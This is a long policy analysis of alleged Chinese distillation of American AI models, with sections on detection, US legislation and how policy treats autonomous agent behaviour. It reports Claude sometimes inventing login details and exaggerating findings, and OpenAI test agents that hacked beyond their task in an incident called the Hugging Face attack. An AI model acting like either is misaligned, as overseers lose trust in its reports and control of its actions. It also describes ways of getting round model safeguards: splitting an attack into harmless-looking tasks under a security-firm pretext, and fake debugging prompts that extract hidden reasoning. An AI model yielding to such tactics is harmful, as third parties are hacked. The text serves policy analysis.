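On 8 September 2026, five weeks before publishing their guidance on control incidents, the NSA and CISA joined the FBI in accusing six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. Their joint report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale, the deception used to gain access, and the companies' alleged dependence on it.

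### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy a skill, such as fixing software bugs, writes or generates prompts that call for it. The developer sends these to a stronger model (the "teacher"), collects the answers and filters them, for example by running each piece of code and discarding any that fails. It then trains its own model (the "student") on the prompts and the remaining answers. Kobie (2026) notes in *What is AI distillation?* that this can be faster and cheaper than developing the ability from scratch.

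In its simplest form, the training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer so far. The quantity falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's answers. The student therefore learns to answer as the teacher would, at least on prompts like those in the training set.

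An answer alone doesn't show how the teacher model reached it, so developers also try to obtain the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the student model learns from the teacher's judgement instead of imitating its text.

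Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its skills, including ones nobody thought to ask about. A distiller gets only the skills its prompts draw out, and still needs a reasonably good model of its own to train. But a distiller can reach the model with only an account, whereas stealing weights usually means breaking into a well-guarded system or having help from an insider.

### What a student learns

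Distillation can transfer reasoning ability effectively. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1, its own reasoning model. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The same base model scored only 47% when trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. Because DeepSeek owned R1, the experiment shows the value of distillation but isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied anyone else's model.

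The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to the American models on familiar tests and far behind them on several others. This fits Reuters' conclusion, but training on material similar to the public tests would produce the same pattern.

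The amount of data also limits how much of a model's ability distillation can explain. Developers pretrain frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens of another model's answers can't have supplied most of the knowledge of a model trained on them. Those answers could matter much more in post-training, the later stage that improves performance on particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to affect intermediate releases first, and limits on computing power to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

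### The companies' accusations

In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google also reported an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

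Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. In June it made a larger allegation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, includes that allegation in its totals.

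| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | June 2026 |

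DeepSeek, the best known of the four, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. Within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

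If these details are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of what the companies did with the answers, because Anthropic could not see its competitors' training runs. A company that only wanted to compare Claude with its own model might also send many thousands of prompts. However, it would have less reason to ask Claude to reconstruct its reasoning, and an ordinary comparison needs far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

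### What the agencies added in September

The advisory gave these accusations the government's backing and extended them to StepFun and Z.AI, the developer also known as Zhipu. The agencies set out what each company allegedly copied:

| Company | Alleged period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from all four developers | R1 and V3 |
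| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | 18, including Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Step 4's coding and agent skills |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

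The advisory is more specific than most official accusations, but the agencies give little that an outsider could check. They describe the six companies individually but don't give the number of accounts or requests for any of them. Some details also match Anthropic's February report, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so the advisory may be repeating Anthropic's evidence on those points rather than confirming it independently.

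The dates in the DeepSeek entry conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed, and two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, but that would not explain why the list includes models that came out after mid-2025.

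Moonshot's list has weaknesses too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use, so copying it would hardly be theft. It also counts Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image separately, which are two names for the same image model. These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without much checking, though they don't show that the central allegation is false.

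The claim about Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is more serious. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, had already made it in June. Fable 5 came out that month, and CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Moonshot therefore had less than two months to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, which is enough time for post-training but not for Fable 5 to have shaped the whole model. VOA reports that Moonshot denies that K3's improvements came from distillation and attributes them to changes to its architecture.

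The agencies also judge that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer this and present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the copying. The documents Reuters reviewed show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This makes it more plausible that officials knew companies were using American models, but distillation is a common technique, and encouraging it doesn't show that officials approved of fraudulent accounts.

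### Finding distillers in account data

Developers can rarely detect distillation from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an ordinary customer might well write. Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

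Providers therefore look at how accounts behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for:

- An account runs around the clock, without the pauses of a human user.
- A new subscription reaches its maximum usage almost at once.
- One person's subscription handles as much traffic as a large firm.
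- Many accounts act in step, or the data identifying them suddenly changes.

Coordination is the most important of these signs because distillers can spread their requests thinly across many accounts. Anthropic says the companies bought access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and mixed in other customers' requests. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send.

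A detector that checks each account separately will also flag many innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 100,000 ordinary customers' accounts, so only about 18% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. Evidence that links accounts, such as a shared payment method, can reduce these errors considerably.

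False accusations matter because the agencies recommend acting on suspicion. They want providers to check identities more carefully and to make answers less useful for training, for instance by showing less of the reasoning or varying the style. A provider could also move a suspected distiller to a weaker model without saying so. Telling the distiller would help it evade the measure, but a wrongly suspected customer would pay full price for worse answers and might never learn why.

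Outside evaluators face a similar risk because they also send many difficult, repetitive prompts. If a provider secretly weakened its answers, the evaluator would underestimate what the model can do. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and third-party evaluators about such changes. Providers can do this only when they know who those people are, so independent researchers using ordinary accounts are still at risk.

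The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know, because each sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing this by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. SecureWorld objects that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise wider sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

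Providers can make distillation harder without identifying who is doing it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Restricting access to reasoning also hinders monitoring, because the written reasoning that a student model could learn from is some of the best evidence of why an agent misbehaved.

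### Memoranda, bills and sanctions

The White House had taken up the issue months before the advisory. On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He planned to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, ASIS International reports. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese developers much. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

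The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries extracting key technical features of closed-source American models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, explains that the State Department would publish a list of attackers. The government could then impose financial sanctions on them or add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031.

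A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill then seems to have stalled. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in committee in August, and on 15 November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. The bill targets distillation, although its title refers to "model theft". Laws on hacking and trade secrets already cover most ways of stealing weights.

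A smaller bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, went to a House committee in October. It would have NIST work with companies to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST and the companies would first have to agree on what a distillation attack is. That definition would be useful even without the standards, because a sanctions law needs to distinguish covert copying from ordinary use of a rival's product.

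The government has threatened sanctions but does not appear to have imposed any over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that they would be "on the table" when copying became theft of intellectual property. By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List for this reason, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

The stronger measures concern chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills, which do not include H.R. 8283, cover chips and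 chipmaking equipment.

### China's denial and the question of ordinary practice

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The state newspaper Global Times reported the reply (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. In July it had countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

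Chinese officials were less combative in private. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments, according to the American official who described the exchange to Reuters.

The ministry is right about the technique, since American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones and, as Reuters notes, distillation isn't illegal. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The accusation is also awkward for American companies to make, because authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

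But the objection doesn't address the allegation about access. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false identities doesn't have the owner's permission, which a licence can give to people who distil a published open-weight model. Distillation of Chinese open-weight models by American companies would be comparable only if those companies also broke the licence or deceived the provider, and the ministry alleges neither in its statement, as Chen and Li report it.

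Whether unauthorised distillation is theft is a separate question. A breach of terms of service is normally a contract dispute, and the provider still has its model afterwards. The strongest reasons for treating it as more than a contract dispute are the fraudulent accounts and the attempts to extract reasoning the provider had hidden. A large number of prompts is a much weaker reason, because many paying customers also send large numbers of prompts.

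### How much Chinese progress distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, a stronger claim than their public evidence supports. To support it, they would need to show how much worse the Chinese models would be without training on answers from American models, and only the Chinese companies could test that directly.

In SCSP's chart of approximate Epoch Capabilities Index scores, the gap between the leading American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing had therefore happened by the time the alleged campaigns had been running for a few months, and the gap grew during the period when the agencies describe heavy copying. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and a student model could fall behind simply because its teacher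 was improving faster. Still, the chart is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation alone drove Chinese progress, and SCSP also credits Chinese developers with genuine engineering gains.

By 2026 the gap was small again. SCSP gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158. The best score on the index rose from 150 to 166 in roughly the year after GPT-5's release, so a five-point gap represents about four months of progress. In July 2026, AISI made a similar estimate from different tasks, putting leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tests.

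A lag of several months is consistent with either distillation or independent development. Distillation would produce a lag because the student's developer has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers and train on them. Developers working independently would also lag. They read the same published research, learn from a competitor's release that something is possible, and get similar computing power later or more cheaply. More copying, better engineering or more chips could each have caused the fall in AISI's estimate since 2025. If a Chinese model matched an American one before the American model's release, that would be evidence against distillation from that model.

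A better test would be to see which skills improve. Distillation would be the likely cause if a student model gained mainly in the narrow areas its developer had targeted and a comparable model trained without American data did not. Another test would be to see what happens when providers cut off access. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release shortly after American developers strengthened their defences. But the restriction on overseas computing arrived at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. One of Reuters' sources blamed the American restrictions for a possible delay into 2027.

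Moonshot's expectations suggest that computing power is a major constraint. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Distilled answers evidently don't remove the need for large training runs. Anthropic cites the same dependence in support of export controls, arguing that restricting chips limits both independent training and large-scale distillation.

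### Copied abilities without safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a distilled model probably won't keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because many safeguards aren't in the teacher's answers. A classifier that blocks hacking requests is separate software, and the student's developer never receives it. The developer may also filter out refusals, since it is paying for useful answers. If it then publishes the student's weights, anyone can use the copied skills, and nobody can withdraw the weights.

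The argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. A student model learns little directly about making biological weapons from a teacher model that refuses to discuss them, unless someone bypasses the teacher's safeguards. But providers openly sell coding and tool use, which are also useful for hacking. Anthropic says the distillers mostly wanted these skills.

CAISI found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models and, together with AISI, in Kimi K3, but this doesn't show that distillation is responsible. A developer that trains a model entirely on its own data also has to add safeguards afterwards, and a distiller can choose to add them too. The strength of these safeguards may depend more on how much effort the companies put into safety than on where they got their training data.

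Open release is also a risk without distillation, because users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including an American one. Preventing distillation would reduce this risk only to the extent that it slowed the Chinese companies' progress. A delay could still give companies time to fix the flaws that new models find, and Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, argues that every month gained is a month to build safeguards. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long the delay would be. If most of the progress comes from the Chinese companies' own work, stopping every fraudulent account would lengthen the four-to-seven-month lag only a little.

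## Policy attention to copying and to autonomous behaviour compared

Before July 2026, it was partly true that the United States worried more about copies of existing models than about what the next models would do. This is much less true now, and it describes Britain and the EU poorly in both periods. The September advisory could still suggest that governments worry more about copying, because in it three American security agencies backed the companies' complaints about distillation.

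### The American record

The table lists US federal documents, bills, hearings, inquiries and agreements from 2025 and 2026 by main subject. "Capability" means what models can do, and "behaviour" means what agents do without instructions. Each bill appears once, at its first formal step. The table leaves out chip controls, state laws, speeches, draft bills and general measures such as the White House accord. It relies on published accounts, so it probably misses some minor items.

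| Date | Federal action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Capability |
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of three DeepSeek models | Capability |
| After 6 November 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability |
| 16 April 2026 | House China committee hearing | Copying |
| 23 April 2026 | White House memo on distillation | Copying |
| April 2026 | H.R. 8283, the distillation sanctions bill | Copying |
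| April or May 2026 | State Department cable on distillation | Copying |
| Spring 2026 | Guidance with four allies on adopting agents | Behaviour |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Capability |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Capability |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Behaviour |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI | Capability |
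| 3 September 2026 | House bill on security standards for agents | Behaviour |
| 8 September 2026 | Joint advisory on distillation | Copying |
| September 2026 | Senator Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Behaviour |
| 25 September 2026 | Agreement with China on an incident channel | Behaviour |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate hearing on rogue agents | Behaviour |
| 1 October 2026 | AI Agent Accountability Act | Behaviour |
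| 16 October 2026 | Practices for control incidents | Behaviour |
| 22 October 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act | Copying |
| 24 November 2026 | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Capability |

Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the table has six entries on capability, four on copying and one on behaviour. Afterwards it has two on capability, two on copying and seven on behaviour. By a simple count, copying therefore did not get more attention than new capabilities, even in the earlier period. But three of the six early capability entries are evaluations of Chinese models, which reflect concern about a rival as much as about new dangers. Without them, the earlier period has four entries on copying and three on capability.

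The early capability work also hardly addressed what agents do unprompted. The September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have a federal body examine models for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties, according to Capitol Releases. Executive Order 14409 concerned hacking ability.

Congress changed direction within days of OpenAI's disclosure. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill of 23 July that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) links this proposal to the attack as well.

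Copying remained on the policy agenda. On 22 July, Johnson (2026) reported the accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. A later CyberScoop article dated the accusation to June, but Johnson's report suggests it came in the same week as OpenAI's disclosure.

These counts measure what the government published, not its effort or the results. CAISSI kept testing models after June without publishing most of the results, so that work is missing from the table. A count based only on dates would also overstate the response to the Hugging Face attack by including Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July and cited the attack, but he had already released a draft on 29 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes that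 draft as a consumer measure with a federal registry of trusted agents. The table therefore omits the bill.

### Threats, money and speed

Officials still threaten stronger action over copying than over autonomous behaviour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, and the agencies named six Chinese companies in September. The October guidance on control incidents names no company and asks only for voluntary steps. However, OpenAI faces inquiries that name it, including Hawley's, so officials do treat autonomous behaviour as someone's responsibility.

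H.R. 8283 has also passed a House committee, while none of the agent bills in the table appears to have had a committee vote.

No binding federal duty deals specifically with copying or autonomous behaviour. The nearest measure for copying is the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead. But the rule applies to Chinese AI companies whether or not they have copied a model through distillation. Binding duties to report incidents come from US states and the EU.

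Budgets are a poor guide to priorities here, because neither copying nor autonomous behaviour has a dedicated budget. The closest comparison is between agencies. A funding bill that the House passed in January 2026 included $235 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, according to IANS's *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026). That is more than 23 times CAISI's $10 million, but the bureau polices exports of many technologies, and most of its work is unrelated to distillation.

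The government responded faster to autonomous behaviour by agents than to copying. Anthropic made its detailed accusations about distillation on 23 February 2026. The White House memo came 59 days later and the joint advisory 197 days later. After OpenAI's disclosure about agents in July, the first bill came within two days and the joint guidance after 87. The delay on copying is much longer if it is counted from OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. H.R. 8283, which The Straits Times called the first significant step by Congress on the issue, came 15 months after that accusation.

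Part of the difference is that OpenAI admitted what its agents had done, whereas the Chinese companies' conduct is disputed. The policy response to autonomous behaviour could also be timed from an earlier date, since researchers had published evidence of unsafe propensities in 2025.

### Britain and the EU

British and European officials have focused on capabilities and incidents throughout, mainly through AISI's tests and the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have issued anything like the September advisory or named a company for distilling models. One likely reason is that the advisory concerns models from four American developers.

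The summer's incidents also had an effect in Europe, where they changed the subject of official documents more than their number. AISI, which had mostly measured models' skills, began simulating unauthorised attacks. The Commission could rely on its existing reporting rules, whereas the US government had no equivalent to enforce.

### The case for putting copying first

Supporters of action on copying can point to an identifiable adversary, and a government can impose sanctions on a company much more easily than it can correct a tendency in a model. In written testimony to the House China committee in April, Mahmood argued that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to "steal and subvert" American AI, and that the government had to act before these methods escalated. In its own report, according to The Straits Times, the committee urged the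 Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and recommended referring cases for possible prosecution.

But the developer of an agent that acts outside its instructions can also be identified, and an American developer, unlike a company in Beijing, is within reach of American courts.

Identifying distillers is harder than the list of names suggests. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the objection that H.R. 8283 relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. The bill's public list of attackers could also rest on AI companies' claims that nobody has independently checked. Critics want the bill limited to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. That would be sensible, given the mistakes in the September advisory's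 lists of models.

Anthropic adds that copies may lack the original's safeguards, though there is little evidence that distillation itself is to blame.

Supporters also fear that the United States will lose its lead. Hansen opens with the Hugging Face attack and argues that passing H.R. 8283 would be a good first response because it would give the country more time to develop its models safely. Representative George Whitesides makes a similar argument for the AI Cyber Defense Act. But the attack came from an American developer's own test, and a law against distillation would not have prevented it. The extra time would help only if developers used it to improve safety, and neither bill appears to require that.

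### What the developers stand to gain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have a commercial interest in action against distillation. The Straits Times reports that they worry imitations could undercut their prices and take their customers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds that developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and don't want a rival to give the results away.

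The accusations may be true despite this interest, but the companies also supply most of the evidence. Developers have an incentive not to report failures by their own agents, since a candid report can expose them to lawsuits and investigations. Officials are therefore likely to hear about copying sooner than about internal failures.

Developers had a commercial reason to publicise the copying of their models, but nobody had a similar reason to publicise what agents were doing in internal tests. This difference may explain some of the pattern in the table. OpenAI sent its memo on distillation to the House China committee in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's public accusations, and the hearing, the later memo and the bill all followed in April.

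### The case for putting new behaviour first

A student model can learn a dangerous skill from a teacher model only if the teacher already has it. Testing the original developer's model can therefore reveal a danger before copies spread it. The warning might come four to seven months ahead, if AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills applies here.

Ziosi and her co-authors argue more broadly for gathering evidence from developers and checking it. They point out that models have already found unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. In their view, better evidence reduces both the risk that governments act too early and lock in bad policies and the risk that they wait and leave people exposed to serious harm.

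The main objection is that watching American companies alone would not be enough, because some new dangers will appear first elsewhere. Chinese developers' models could acquire abilities or undesirable behaviours that no American model has. An early warning also does little good if nobody acts on it before an unprotected copy is available.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows the danger of legislating in a hurry, because it was written in response to the Hugging Face attack but might not apply to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured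 testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never released.

Governments still have better reason to prioritise monitoring new behaviour than detecting copying. Monitoring would also help officials judge how dangerous a copy would be, whereas catching someone distilling a model reveals almost nothing about what the original does unprompted. How strong this reason is depends on access to developers' internal tests, which most governments lack.

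### Customer accounts and the espionage case

Efforts to prevent copying and to monitor autonomous behaviour compete for some of the same people. The NSA and CISA wrote both the advisory on distillation and the guidance on control incidents, which appeared within six weeks of each other. The agencies can evidently work on both, but outsiders can't see what they delayed to do so. The two aims can also conflict, since hiding a model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from outside researchers.

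Monitoring customers' accounts serves both aims. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an example. In mid-September the company's staff noticed suspicious activity, and over the next ten days they mapped its extent, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them.

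The group told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. To recognise the attack, Anthropic had to look at many requests together, as it does when looking for distillation. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, faster than any human hacker could.

Anthropic said that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had made only a handful of decisions in each campaign. Security researchers doubted that the attack was so autonomous, and objected that the report contained no technical traces that other defenders could use to check it. Anthropic also said that Claude had sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings. China denied involvement. These disputes are more about how much the AI did and who was behind the attack than about whether somebody misused Claude.

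Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had used similar methods against distillers, according to Tom's Hardware. In one prompt, a user pretended to be in a debugging session and asked the model to repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. Anthropic banned accounts and blocked the internet addresses of particular organisations. But a developer can also buy records of conversations from services whose customers used the model legitimately. No account behaves suspiciously in that case, so the provider has little to detect.

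A developer's own agents are harder to monitor because they have no customer account to examine. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. Many of the signs that expose a distiller are also normal in a large internal test, where hundreds of copies of a model may work in sync around the clock, and even attack commands are expected if the test involves hacking.

Account monitoring also looks mainly for customers with bad intentions. An internal agent can stray even when its operator gave it a legitimate task, so the monitor has to compare the agent's actions with that task. Even if a government received every provider's customer data, the data would not show what agents were doing in OpenAI's research network.

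### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold companies liable for what such agents do. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, the day after a Senate subcommittee heard evidence on rogue agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its main provisions:

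- An operator would be liable under the main federal hacking law for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either of them.

This would fit the Hugging Face attack better than the Kill Switch Act does. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it knew about the agents' hacking ability because it was testing that ability. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI had been reckless and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June would be important evidence. The hacking law currently requires intent, which makes such a case difficult.

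Hawley argues that liability would give companies every incentive to keep their products safe. It could also discourage them from looking for problems, since a company that tests an agent's hacking skill creates proof of what it knew. The bill's phrase "had reason to know" reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because a company couldn't escape liability simply by not running the test. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill doesn't require anyone to monitor agents or report incidents, so it would complement reporting laws rather than replace them.

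Operators may have less control than the bill implies. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer could then be liable for an agent whose training and internal records it has never seen. Courts may shape the rules before Congress does, since Florida's attorney general and a nonprofit have already sued OpenAI.

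Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November and had shown no sign of progress on it by early December. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, though Bessent told a House hearing in September that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", as FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports.

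If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which may improve the bill's chances. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

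### The US–China incident channel

The United States accuses Chinese companies of copying, but it has also agreed to share warnings with China. After a summit on 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel with China for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the channel would let either side warn the other quickly about serious incidents. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as under development. As of early December, there was no public evidence that it was working.

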